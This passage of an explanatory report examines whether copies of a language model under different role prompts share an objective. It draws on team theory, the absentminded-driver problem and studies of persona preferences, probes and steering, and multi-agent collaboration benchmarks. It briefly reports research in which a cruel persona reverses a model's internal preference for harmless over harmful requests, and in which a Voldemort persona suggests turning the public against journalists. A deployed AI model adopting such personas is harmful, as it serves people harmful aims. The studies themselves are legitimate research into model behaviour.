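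Emmons and colleagues prove that this is general. If no small change to the common strategy would improve the team's result, then no single member can improve it by changing strategy alone, however large the change. Suppose that one member could improve the team's result by switching to some action, and let every member shift a tiny amount of probability to that action. Nearly always, either nobody's behaviour changes or exactly one member's does, and that one change improves the result on average. So the small common shift would improve the result, which contradicts the assumption. In team theory's terms, a common strategy that is locally best is person-by-person optimal. An owner who changes one instance's prompt at a time may therefore see no benefit from any change, even when changing two prompts together would solve the problem.

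The coin toss is also fragile. If one taxi is even slightly more likely to drive home than to work, the other does better by always driving to work. Emmons and colleagues show that, outside some special cases, a locally best common strategy withstands small joint changes exactly when it involves no randomness. The best common strategy they found was random in 36% to 60% of computer-generated games with random payoffs, but never in games designed to reward identical choices.

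Without labels, robots sometimes do better by all taking the same action than by trying to divide the work. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that earn 1 if all choose action *a*, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the rest choose *c*, and nothing otherwise. If each robot chose *b* a tenth of the time and *c* otherwise, exactly one would choose *b* only 39% of the time, so the best common strategy is for all of them to choose *a*. With a label marking which robot should choose *b*, the team could earn the larger reward every time.

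Running the same policy helps copies when a task requires them to agree. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested independent copies of a model in one-shot games without messages. In one game, the players had to choose the same option but preferred different ones. Both copies chose option A and received payoffs of 3 and 2, whereas the equilibrium in which players randomize independently gives each 1.2. The copies coordinated even though their payoffs differed, so coordinating does not show that players are a team.

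Copies can also share an arbitrary code that nobody taught them. In a game from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), players can remove a wall for a guaranteed reward of 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently uses a switched-on light to mean a cat, so its copies can coordinate with each other. Other models do not share this convention, and different models playing together score well below 5. Copies begin with some of the conventions that Witsenhausen's two members would have to arrange in advance. A firm that later replaces one copy with another company's model could lose these conventions without noticing.

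The figure of 100% assumes that the policy uses the labels to choose different tasks, which does not happen automatically. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports that identical agents acting at the same time without messages fail both to divide contested targets and to converge on shared ones. With a publicly known role or random sampling, they still chose the same targets when they needed to divide them. Asking them to predict one another led them to choose different targets when they needed to agree. A title such as "senior analyst" may therefore do little unless the prompt also specifies who takes which pages.

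Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used a guessing game in which all the instances pursue one group goal but identical strategies fail. Each of ten instances of GPT-4.1 proposes a whole number, and the sum has to match a hidden target. The instances do not see one another's guesses or know how many others there are. They learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too low" by adding 5, the sum rises by 50 and may overshoot. All ten then lower their guesses together, and the sum can swing back and forth around the target. If nine kept their guesses fixed, the tenth could reach the target by adjusting its own guess, provided its range was wide enough.

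Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three conditions. Instances had only the rules in the first condition. In the second, each also had a persona with a name, an occupation, personality traits and values. The third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. Personas made the instances differ more consistently in how high they guessed or how fast they adjusted, and the instruction increased these differences further. Riedl also measured how well the current guesses of three instances predicted the group's next error, as a sign of whether their behaviour fitted together. This measure was about zero with the rules alone and with personas, and clearly positive only when the instances were also told to think about other agents.

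Yet the groups' success rates did not differ significantly across the three conditions. The instruction may have helped indirectly by making the instances' behaviour more complementary, but the evidence for this was marginal (p = 0.053). The personas made the instances different but did not assign them complementary parts in the game, as a numbered task list would. In preliminary runs with groups of 3 to 15, each additional member lowered the odds of success by about 8%. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1, which makes a model's choices more random, increased the odds by about 50%. This fits the arithmetic for copies without labels, which can differ only through randomness.

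### One player who forgets

Yüksel and Saldi proved that random draws cannot improve on a static team's best fixed rules, but their result lets each member have its own rule. Copies with identical inputs must all use the same rule, which puts them in the position of a single person with a poor memory, so randomness can still help them.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe an absentminded driver who must leave a motorway at the second exit to get home. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. Home is worth 4, and driving past both exits leads to a motel, worth 1. At an exit, the driver cannot tell whether it is the first or the second. A fixed plan to leave always ends in the dangerous area, and a fixed plan to continue always ends at the motel. If the driver leaves with probability x at each exit, the expected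 payoff is 4x(1 − x) + (1 − x)², which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at x = 1/3. Randomizing helps because only then can the driver continue at the first exit and leave at the second.

Piccione and Rubinstein credit a 1957 paper by John Isbell with the idea that such a forgetful player can stand for an organization of many agents with the same interests. The organization may forget because its agents cannot communicate well or because it has to keep their instructions simple. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) likewise count team games with limited communication as cases of imperfect recall. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) note that it can be useful to treat all the running copies of one program as a single agent whose parts do not have access to the same information. Their example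 is a recommendation program on many phones that cannot communicate during the day. The program collects very little information about what people like if every copy shows its user the same content, and more if each copy picks at random.

The absentminded driver also shows how a copy can go wrong by reasoning as if it alone were deciding. Suppose the driver plans always to continue. On reaching an exit, the driver thinks there is an even chance that it is the second one, where leaving is worth 4, so leaving now seems to be worth 2 on average, against 1 for continuing. But the driver would reason the same way at the first exit, and so would leave there and end up in the dangerous area, which is worth 0. Instances in a firm could make a similar mistake. If each notices that nobody has the job of checking the wage figures and drops its own work to do it, the figures are checked several times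 but the report is never written.

One way to avoid this is for the driver to treat the behaviour at the other exit as fixed. If the plan is to leave a third of the time, three in five of the driver's visits to an exit are to the first one. Leaving and continuing are then both worth 1.6, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. Another way is for the driver to assume that any new decision will apply at both exits. With the same method of estimating which exit it is, the driver then leaves with probability 5/9, which is worth only about 1.19 from the start. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues use a different rule for the beliefs in this second approach, and the driver then has no reason to abandon the best plan there either.

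A plan can pass either test without being the best one. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a player makes two choices and forgets the first before making the second. An inferior pair of choices can pass because changing just one of them would not help, as with the two report formats. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding the best plan for a forgetful player is NP-hard in general, even when every decision looks the same to the player. Treating all the copies as one agent therefore does not make the team's problem easy. It also does not establish that they share an objective, because the theory assumes a single payoff for the whole player. If each of two copies has the objective of getting its own section accepted, there are two payoffs, so in this theory the copies are two players even though they have the same weights.

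### Members who start from different beliefs

A team's members also need common beliefs, meaning that they start from the same probabilities. Suppose the manager and the reviewer both value a correct report on time at 1, a correct report a week late at 0.8 and a wrong report at 0. Each should send a draft that is ready today if it thinks the chance of a serious mistake is below 20%. If, on the same evidence, the manager puts that chance at 10% and the reviewer at 30%, the manager will send the draft and the reviewer will hold it back, even though they have the same values.

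Başar (1985), in *An Equilibrium Theory for Multiperson Decision Making with Multiple Probabilistic Models*, analysed teams whose members agree on the loss but not on the probabilities. Each member then minimizes a different expected loss, so the team problem becomes a game and the order of decisions matters. In a true team, the best rules are the same whether the members choose them together or one member announces its rule and the other responds. When the members' beliefs differ, the one that goes first can gain by choosing a rule that influences the other's.

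In the warehouse example, without messages and with independent evidence, each instance's best weight on its own evidence was 1/3. Suppose instead that the analyst believes the two kinds of evidence have a correlation of 0.5, while the searcher still believes they are independent. If neither goes first, the searcher's weight remains 1/3 and the analyst's rises to 4/9, because the analyst expects the searcher's evidence to point the same way as its own. If the searcher is right, the expected loss rises only from 1.33 to 1.37. But if the searcher can announce its rule first, its best weight falls to 0.30. It gives up a little accuracy in its own chapter so that the analyst, which it considers overconfident, will also lower its weight, to about 0.43. The searcher is acting strategically even though both instances are trying to minimise the same total loss.

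Başar also studied whether members can reach an equilibrium by repeatedly adjusting to each other's latest rule. They always can if they share the same beliefs and the loss is quadratic and strictly convex, as in the warehouse example. If their beliefs differ, the process may not settle and a stable equilibrium may not exist, although Başar finds that small differences usually don't cause this problem. In the simplest case, where each member observes and chooses one number and the uncertainty is normally distributed, a stable equilibrium always exists if the members disagree only about how closely their observations are related. Larger disagreements about how variable the evidence is can prevent one.

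Copies of one model may act as if they started from different beliefs, even though they had the same training. Reading different pages is not enough to show this, because the resulting disagreements would disappear if both instances read everything. But a role prompt might change an instance's beliefs without giving it any evidence. "You are a sceptical reviewer, and most first drafts contain errors" raises the number of errors the reviewer expects before it has seen a draft, and the manager's prompt contains no such line. Context could have a similar effect if an instance that had just read about several failed warehouses became more pessimistic about an unrelated one. A member that reasoned correctly would disregard irrelevant material, so an instance that does not will act as if it had started from different probabilities.

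To check for this, one can keep c the same, change only r, and ask each instance for its probability of a serious mistake. The instances' choices alone would not show whether their probabilities differ. A reviewer that accepts the manager's 10% but values a late report at 0.95 will also hold back the draft, since sending it is worth only 0.9. If the owner had good evidence that one draft in ten contains a serious mistake, the owner could put that figure in both prompts. A reviewer that had only overestimated the risk should then send the draft, while one that cares less about delay would still hold it back.

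## How far a role prompt changes what an instance prefers

Researchers have begun to test whether a prompt can change a model's preferences, and not only its expectations. They mostly do this by offering the model choices.

### Measuring preferences from choices

The usual method is to show a model two options at a time, such as two tasks, and record which one it picks. After thousands of choices, researchers fit a number to each option, its utility, so that options with higher utilities win more often. The version that Mantas Mazeika and colleagues applied to language models in 2025 assumes that an option's appeal varies a little from one choice to the next, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing option *i* over option *j* is then

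Φ((μi − μj) / √(σi² + σj²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two options have equal utilities, each wins half the time. If the gap between them is as large as the denominator, the better one wins 84% of the time.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models shared some tastes, such as preferring technical jobs to real estate work, and the more capable ones had stronger and more coherent preferences. But a preference that shows up in choices may not affect how hard a model works. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Utilities fitted to the models' choices had predicted over 85% of a separate set of choices, but the models' preferred outcomes did not act as incentives.

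To see how a role prompt changes preferences, researchers repeat the measurement under each prompt and compare the two lists of utilities. Each list's zero point and unit are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale, so researchers usually compare the lists by their correlation, *r*. It is 1 if the two lists lie on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, 0 if they have no linear relation, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises.

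Two instances share an objective only if their utilities for the organization's outcomes correlate at exactly 1. Members who maximize expected utility rank every gamble in the same order only if one member's utilities are a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant. The manager and reviewer who valued a late report at 0.8 and 0.95 disagreed about sending a draft with a one-in-ten chance of a serious mistake, even though their utilities correlate at 0.99. A difference this small is hard to detect because measurement error keeps the correlation below 1 even when the prompt stays the same.

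Most experiments also measure preferences over tasks, which differ from preferences over the organization's outcomes. The correlation between two instances' task preferences therefore does not establish whether they share an objective. A cost analyst who would rather build a spreadsheet than write a summary may rank finished reports exactly as the manager does, even if their task preferences barely correlate. Two instances might both prefer checking figures to writing slogans and still disagree about how much delay a check is worth.

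### One model under seven personas

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how prompts change a model's preferences. The researchers gave two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, pairs of tasks and had them choose which task in each pair to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real requests to ChatGPT, simple instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and requests involving conflicting values.

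Gilg and colleagues compared the default assistant, which has no persona prompt, with six personas on Gemma. The mathematician loves problems with a definite answer, the strategist wants power, the contrarian avoids the obvious choice, the slacker avoids effort, Aura believes it has an inner life, and Damien Kross enjoys cruelty. The personas' choices matched their descriptions. The slacker's favourites included a true-or-false question about whether sharks are mammals, while the mathematician ranked a scene for a romantic comedy near the bottom.

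Utilities were weakly positively correlated between most pairs of personas. The highest correlation was 0.51, between the mathematician and the strategist, so each one's utilities account for about a quarter of the variation in the other's. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the default assistant's. On a sample of 200 tasks, the utilities of the model prompted with "You are a helpful assistant" correlated at 0.975 with those of the model without a prompt. So adding a role prompt changes very little in itself, and the large differences come from what the prompt describes.

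These figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary job prompt. To get a varied set, Gilg and colleagues grouped fifteen personas by their measured preferences and selected from different groups. The prompts also describe each persona's tastes directly. The mathematician's prompt describes creative writing as feeling like a waste of time, so a model that avoids creative writing is following that description. A prompt to check the arithmetic in a report lists no likes or dislikes.

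Gilg and colleagues also asked whether the personas value tasks using the same internal mechanisms. As a model processes text, its internal activity at any point is a list of numbers, with 5,376 at each layer of Gemma. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Gilg and colleagues fitted the weights on 4,000 tasks to make the sum match the default assistant's utilities, then tested the probe on tasks not used for fitting. The correlation between its predictions and the measured utilities was about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

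They then gave Gemma the evil persona's prompt and applied the same probe to its activity. If the probe had learned only what the default assistant likes, its predictions should have correlated with the evil persona's utilities at about −0.146, the correlation between the two sets of preferences. Instead they correlated at +0.243, which is positive but weak, accounting for only about 6% of the variation. The researchers also trained probes on each of the seven personas and tested them on each of the others. In all 42 cases, the probe's predictions had a higher correlation with the tested persona's utilities than the training persona's own utilities did.

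A second test used 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic, along with responses that fulfilled them. The probe's average score was 4.52 higher for the harmless version with the default assistant, but 1.15 higher for the harmful version under the evil prompt. A similar probe that read the output of a separate text-analysis program still scored the harmless version higher, so the wording of the conversation does not easily explain the reversal. In Qwen, the gap shrank under the evil prompt but did not reverse.

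To test whether this activity affects choices, Gilg and colleagues changed it directly, a technique called steering. They added the probe's scaled weights to Gemma's activity while it processed one task and subtracted them while it processed the other. The default assistant chose the first task about 1% of the time under the strongest steering against that task and about 99% of the time under the strongest steering towards it. Across the six other personas, the average rose from about 5% to about 95%. Steering could also make the evil persona choose a harmless task over a harmful one. These results show that a signal learned from one persona can control the choices of the others in Gemma.

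Personas can share this machinery and still value different things. The sharing also has limits. Steering had little effect on Qwen. In a small trial, the largest swing was 6 percentage points at a strength that worked on Gemma, and 17 points at much greater strengths. When Gilg and colleagues trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights, instead of describing it in a prompt, a probe for either the sadist or the default assistant could barely predict the other's preferences. Removing the probe's direction from Gemma's activity also left at least 98% of its choices unchanged, so the model has other ways to reach the same decisions.

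Gilg and colleagues found no clear preference common to all the personas they tested. If one underlying agent were playing every persona, its preferences might show in each of them, and copies of a model might share an objective whatever their roles. To look for such preferences, they examined the errors that probes made when trained on one persona and applied to another. The errors leaned mainly towards the preferences of the persona on which the probe had been trained. After allowing for that, they found that the errors leaned no more towards the default assistant's preferences than towards those of several other personas, and slightly more towards the mathematician's. This evidence comes from one model and seven deliberately different characters, but it does not support the idea that the roles share an underlying goal.

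*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that a model represents the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different personas, and that these differences affect how well probes and steering work. A probe developed on the default assistant may therefore be less reliable for an instance in another role.

### How close a job is to the default assistant

A reviewer is much more like a helpful assistant than Damien Kross is. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of similarity for 275 roles in three open-weight models. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under five prompts, and a second model judged which answers expressed the role. Lu and colleagues averaged the first model's internal activity over those answers, which gave each role a position in a high-dimensional space. They then looked for the direction along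 which the roles differed most.

That direction was nearly the same in all three models. Roles such as bard, ghost and leviathan were at one end, and evaluator, reviewer, consultant and analyst were at the other, close to the default assistant. Models given roles such as researcher or lawyer typically adopted them but still identified themselves as AIs. Conversations about bounded tasks and coding kept models near their default, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature tended to move them away from it. An instance that compares industrial rents all day should therefore stay fairly close to the default assistant.

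This makes it less likely that the consulting firm's instances differ as much as Gilg's personas, but it does not show that they agree. The main direction measures distance from the default assistant, so an analyst and a reviewer could both be close to the default on it and still differ from each other in other ways. Lu and colleagues also derived the positions from answers to questions such as how one views people who take credit for others' work. Instances in two roles with similar internal activity on such questions might still trade accuracy against delay differently.

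An instance's stated identity is also a poor guide to its preferences. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 30 test items to compare how deeply a model adopts a persona with how far its behaviour changes. The personas were Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Marie Curie, induced in GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B through prompts, examples and, for GPT-4.1, further training. Four GPT-4.1 versions of Voldemort all introduced themselves by that name. But when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version built from examples in its context refused to help, while the version with a system prompt suggested turning the public against the journalists.

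The model adopted the Marie Curie role deeply, but its behaviour barely changed. However, five of the six components of the behavioural score measure refusals of harmful requests and agreement with ordinary values. The score would stay near zero even if the role made the model care far more about accuracy than about deadlines, which is the sort of change that matters to the firm. The results also depend on wording and mostly come from small samples. In one test, replacing a leading question with an open one reduced the score from 0.80 to 0.

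Models differ in how readily they take on such roles. Under a system prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.35 for depth of adoption, against 0.96 for Llama. Haiku rarely refused the questions about its identity, but often answered them as the usual assistant. A study with more ordinary personas suggests that this resistance has limits, so an organization that wants its instances to keep the same values may not be able to rely on choosing a resistant model.

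### Ordinary personas and moral judgments

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave 15 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 questions about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, each answered on a scale from 0 to 5. Each model answered every question ten times as each of 100 personas, including a product manager, an insurance claims adjuster, a government official who enforces fair-trade rules, football fans, students and retired people.

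Costa and colleagues measured two kinds of variation separately. Robustness is high when a model gives nearly the same answer each time it plays the same persona. They calculated it by averaging the standard deviation of repeated answers and taking the reciprocal. Susceptibility is high when the model's average answers differ between personas. For this, they took the standard deviation of the personas' average answers to each question, then averaged it over the questions.

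The most robust model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was about 33 times as robust as the least robust, and the company that made a model explained nearly all the variation in robustness. Susceptibility hardly depended on the company and ranged only from 0.66 to 1.04 points on the six-point scale. The two measures were almost uncorrelated. Costa and colleagues infer that robustness comes mainly from the later training that turns a model into an assistant, while susceptibility comes from the text that models first learn from.

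When Claude Haiku 4.5, which resisted becoming Voldemort, answered repeatedly as one persona, its answers varied by about 0.01 points. Its average answers varied by about 0.75 points from one persona to another, which is typical of the 15 models. So an owner who ran the same reviewer ten times and got the same judgment each time would learn that the reviewer was consistent, but not whether the manager would agree.

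One persona, a sceptical statistician who worries about misreading the results of a certain kind of data analysis, is fairly close to a reviewer. Averaged over the models, its scores were 0.9 to 1.2 points lower than those without a persona on all five moral foundations. Concern about harm fell from 4.11 to 2.91. The prompt does not mention morality, so the models must have made the connection themselves. However, Costa and colleagues highlighted this persona because its effect was unusually large, and a sceptic might give low ratings to almost any statement. They did not report a separate average for the occupational personas. Questionnaire answers also may not match the choices a model makes.

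### The few measurements with occupational roles

Few studies test how a job title affects a model's preferences. A direct test would assign job titles, such as finance officer and safety reviewer, to instances of the same model without describing their goals, then have them choose between outcomes for the organization. No published study appears to have done this, although several come close.

Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, gave five open-weight models personas that specified an occupation, a personality, a political stance or a mood. The models expressed their occupations fairly consistently in surveys, essays, posts and conversations. Llama-3.3-70B also expressed a more consistent personality when its prompt named an occupation (0.16) than when its prompt described a personality (0.27), on a scale from 0, where every response shows the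 same trait, to 1, where responses are spread evenly. Some of this consistency comes from stereotypes about the occupation and some from the model's default character. A job title in a prompt can therefore bring out traits that the job description doesn't mention. However, the study measured how models express themselves, and instances that express different personalities may still prefer the same report.

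*RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing occupational goals. It presents dilemmas for nearly 8,000 role profiles, many of them jobs. Each dilemma sets a value belonging to the role against an ethical one. In one, a trade compliance officer must decide whether to report a minor problem that could delay an urgent shipment. Across 17 models, the share of cases in which the model chose the role's value ranged from 13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 59% for GPT-4.1. Making the dilemmas harder changed these results little.

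In two small models that Lai and colleagues compared by category, the models followed a role's values less often when the role was in technology or government than when it was in a family or caregiving. One model can therefore give different weight to a role's values depending on the role. But Lai and colleagues had GPT-4o write the roles' values to conflict with ethical ones, so the results measure how far a model will follow a role into questionable behavior. A reviewer who wants one more week to check a warehouse report faces no such conflict. Models that reject a role's unethical values might readily adopt its harmless ones, since nothing in their training discourages it.

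*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) uses relevant job titles, including chief financial officer and chief technology officer, but also gives each role its own priorities and private information. If the financial officer objects to a plan, the reason could be the title, the stated priorities or the private information. One model also plays all the roles in a single pass.

A functional role may also alter beliefs. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) argues that roles such as executor and reviewer act as prior assumptions that shape an agent's reasoning. It links this to people's tendency to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on character. An analyst and a reviewer could therefore explain the same mistake differently even if both wanted to fix it.

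One promising method starts from prompts with known goals. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 24 persona prompts that specify how much a model should care about its own payoff, other people's payoffs, inequality and the environment. It then infers from the model's choices how much it cares about each, and compares the results with what the prompts specified. The same kind of inference could estimate how much an instance given a plain job prompt cares about its own section of a report compared with the whole.

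### Trade-offs and risk

Without direct measurements, the best evidence on ordinary prompts comes from changing the kind of document a model writes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task. None of the prompts assigned a persona. The 50 outcomes included gaining or owing money, saving human or animal lives, and a nuclear war.

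The models' overall rankings barely changed. The rank correlation between two contexts averaged 0.96, because the models ranked saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above debt, in almost every context. But Trhlik and colleagues found that about 61% of individual outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. In any single comparison, about 22% did, and the average shift was 2.5 places out of 50.

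Trade-offs changed much more. Trhlik and colleagues estimated how much of one outcome a model would exchange for another by dividing the utility of one by that of the other, with no change set as zero. For the median pair of outcomes, this rate was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most sensitive of the five models, the figure was 3.68. In a related test of preferences between countries, changing the context had a significant effect in 37% of comparisons for one model, compared with 10% for rewording the prompt.

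A shift of this size would be enough to make the consulting firm's manager and reviewer disagree. The manager in the earlier example loses 0.2 by sending a correct report a week late and 1 by sending a wrong one, so it accepts up to a 20% chance of a serious mistake to avoid the delay. If the reviewer's prompt made it weigh a mistake 2.47 times as heavily relative to a delay, the reviewer would accept only about an 8% chance. The two would disagree about whether to delay every draft with a risk between 8% and 20%, even though both rank the three certain outcomes in the same order.

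This calculation uses a number measured on outcomes such as deaths and debts, and preferences about a warehouse report may be more stable. Trhlik and colleagues found the largest changes where a question had no objective answer, and the smallest for extreme events such as nuclear war. They did not determine whether the models' preferences had changed or only their guesses about what the user expected. For example, a model writing a Reddit post might choose what it thinks the poster would choose. Either explanation leads to the same disagreement for the firm, but a wrong guess about what the owner expects should be easier to correct, because the owner can state what they want.

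A shared objective also requires the same attitude to risk. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) estimated risk attitudes in twelve models from an investment task. All were risk-averse, though to different degrees, and their preferences varied between versions of the prompt. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026), three models scored close to 10 on a risk questionnaire when told to answer as a risk-averse person, about 20 as a risk-neutral person and in the high 30s as a risk-seeking one.

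Those prompts stated the attitude explicitly, while "safety reviewer" only implies one. But the models' moral ratings fell by about a point under the statistician's prompt, which did not mention morality. If "safety reviewer" makes an instance even moderately more cautious than "sales manager" does, the two instances will rank some gambles differently and will no longer be a team by the economists' definition.

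## What is lost when a shared task is split between instances

Several experiments from 2026 measure the loss caused by divided information alone. They give every instance the same goal, divide the facts among them, and compare their result with that of one instance that has all the facts.

### Spreading the facts over a team

In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) turned twelve collections of real documents into decision problems for teams of language models. The collections include commercial contracts, tax cases, company filings, medical records and software. To control who knew what, they first had to find the facts that settle each problem. They call a set of facts sufficient if at least one decision is optimal in every version of the problem that fits those facts. A sufficient set is pivotal if removing any one fact would make it insufficient.

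One problem is to calculate CVS Health's digital customers per billion dollars of revenue in each of three divisions and identify the division with the highest ratio. It uses the same company-wide count of 47 million customers for all three. The pivotal facts are that count and the three revenues of $91.4 billion, $169.2 billion and $106.6 billion. The ratios are 0.51, 0.28 and 0.44 million customers per billion dollars, so the first division has the highest. Someone who has only one of the four facts cannot calculate any of the ratios.

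To find such sets, Park and colleagues collected candidate facts from the documents. When it was unclear whether a fact was needed, a model checked whether the answer became uncertain without it. GPT-5.4, which had not been used to build the problems, later rechecked 40 of them. In 129 of 134 cases, it classified part of the answer as unsupported or unresolved after a fact was removed.

Eight models then tried the problems under three conditions. In the first, a single instance received all the pivotal facts. In the second, each team member received one fact, and a coordinator questioned the members one at a time before deciding. In the third, the members had to find their facts in documents they were given. The consulting firm's work is mostly like the third condition, since its web searcher starts with forty pages rather than the one figure the manager needs. The table shows the percentage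 of problems solved, averaged over the models.

| Problems | One instance, all the facts | Team, one fact each | Team, facts in documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contracts | 90.4 | 72.5 | 62.9 |
| Tax calculations | 63.6 | 37.2 | 8.1 |
| Company annual reports | 62.5 | 46.6 | 22.9 |
| Medical records | 79.3 | 44.8 | 12.5 |
| Questions about code | 49.2 | 34.8 | 8.2 |
| All twelve collections | 63.4 | 40.5 | 20.6 |

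Spreading the facts over a team lowers success by 22.9 percentage points on average, and having to find them in documents lowers it by another 19.9. The losses vary a lot between models. GPT-5.5 solved 93.3% of the tax problems alone and 91.1% as a team, while Qwen3-235B fell from 91.1% to 42.2%. Even GPT-5.5 fell from 96.6% to 65.5% on medical records and from 84.4% to 43.8% on questions about code. How well a model solves a problem alone is therefore a poor guide to how well its copies will solve it together.

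Part of the loss in the legal problems came from formatting errors. The two Claude models often returned messages in a format that the software could not read, which ended the attempt. Among legal attempts that reached a valid decision, spreading the facts lowered performance by 20.5 points, compared with 25.5 across all legal attempts.

Teamwork also explains only part of the loss on documents, because a single instance has trouble finding facts in long material too. Qwen3-235B solved 13.3% of the tax problems when one instance read everything, and 6.7% when a team read it in parts. On annual reports, a GPT-5.5 team solved 90.0% and a single instance 73.3%, although some of the single instance's failures may have been unusable outputs rather than wrong answers. Dividing the reading may therefore help an owner with very long documents.

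### How much an ideal team would lose

In the warehouse example, dividing the evidence raised the expected loss by 0.53 because the two instances exchanged no messages, but TeamGym's members can exchange them. A legal problem has 6.4 pivotal facts on average, each about 100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the coordinator can collect 15 messages. If each member repeated its fact when asked, the coordinator would usually have all the information that the single instance had. A team with the best decision rules would therefore lose almost nothing when its members start with the facts, and most of the 22.9 points come from the members' failure to use such rules.

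Park and colleagues link this loss to limits on communication, which some economic models ignore, but those limits seem to explain only part of it. When GPT-5.5 worked on two of the legal collections, raising the maximum message length from 32 to 128 tokens increased success from 55.3% to 78.6%. Raising it again to 256 tokens brought no further gain, so something other than message length was then limiting the team's success.

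Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, come closer to isolating the cause. They define the tax as the average score of one copy of a model that has the whole problem, minus the average score of two copies that each have only part of it and talk until one submits an answer. Neither copy can solve the problem from its part alone. They tested 11 models on 32 kinds of puzzle, scored from 0 to 1. In the spatial puzzles, such as mazes, each copy sees different cells of a grid. The relational puzzles involve networks and family trees, and the constraint puzzles involve tasks such as scheduling meetings. Both copies get the same instructions and neither has a role, so job titles can't give them different goals.

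For an ideal decision-maker, this tax can never be negative. The single copy has all the information that the pair's answer depends on, so an ideal single copy could do whatever the pair does and score at least as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs on the constraint puzzles, which is consistent with the theorem but shows that their single copies were not ideal. A second copy can presumably notice things that the first overlooks.

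The tax was positive in most cases. It averaged 28% of the single copy's score and was about half for the weakest models. To test whether the pairs failed because combining two partial descriptions is hard, Sun and colleagues also gave both descriptions to one copy, in exactly the form the pair received them.

| Puzzles | One copy, whole problem | One copy, both partial views | Two copies, one view each |
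|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relational | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Constraint | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

A single copy loses only 0.03 to 0.05 when it has to combine the views. The remaining 80% to 86% of the loss appears only when the views are in different contexts and the copies have to talk. The copies had up to 50 exchanges, and most of the puzzles are small enough that each copy could have typed out its whole view in its first message, so an ideal pair would avoid almost all of this loss.

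These results come from pairs working on artificial puzzles, so the percentages may not apply to a firm that writes reports. TeamGym's documents are closer to that kind of work, and its teams also succeeded much less often when the facts were divided among their members.

### Where the conversation fails

Sun and colleagues had a model describe what went wrong in 700 failed conversations and sorted the descriptions into four stages: grounding, querying, integrating and rechecking. A conversation is grounded if every claim comes from something one copy can see. It includes querying if a copy asks its partner for a specific fact. The copies integrate if they write down the combined facts before proposing an answer. They recheck if the copy that receives the proposal works through it again before either copy submits it.

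Failures of grounding can look competent. In one street-map puzzle, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed walls from its own map with the rows and columns swapped, so that a wall at (3,1) became one at (1,3). Its partner had the same weights but did not notice the mistake. It corrected some coordinates in the next message but never questioned the walls, and the two agreed on a route around obstacles that did not exist.

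Two copies of GPT-4o-mini took turns announcing clues and drawing conclusions on a logic puzzle, but neither asked for a clue it lacked, and they got one of twelve answers right. In a maze, copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on a single step and then stopped without combining their maps. In another maze, a copy of the same model drew a combined map with a wall at (3,4), proposed a route through that cell, declared the cell open and submitted the answer in the same message, so its partner had no chance to recheck it.

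A separate model looked for the four behaviours in every conversation. At least two were missing from 67% of the failed conversations, and all four from 22%. This does not establish that the missing behaviours caused the failures, since a pair that is already confused may stop asking questions. Sun and colleagues therefore added four instructions to the prompt. Each copy had to give the source of its claims, ask its partner a specific question in its second message, and write out the combined facts before proposing an answer. Neither copy could submit an answer until the other had visibly redone the calculation.

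The instructions recovered 38% of the tax, with a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 52%. The share was 27% for spatial puzzles, 41% for relational ones and 53% for constraint puzzles. The conversations had fewer turns but longer messages than before, so the copies did not improve just by talking for more rounds. The gain on spatial puzzles almost disappeared when Sun and colleagues left out the instruction to recheck. The same happened on relational puzzles when they left out the instruction to give sources. These comparisons are uncertain because the intervals for each type of puzzle are wide.

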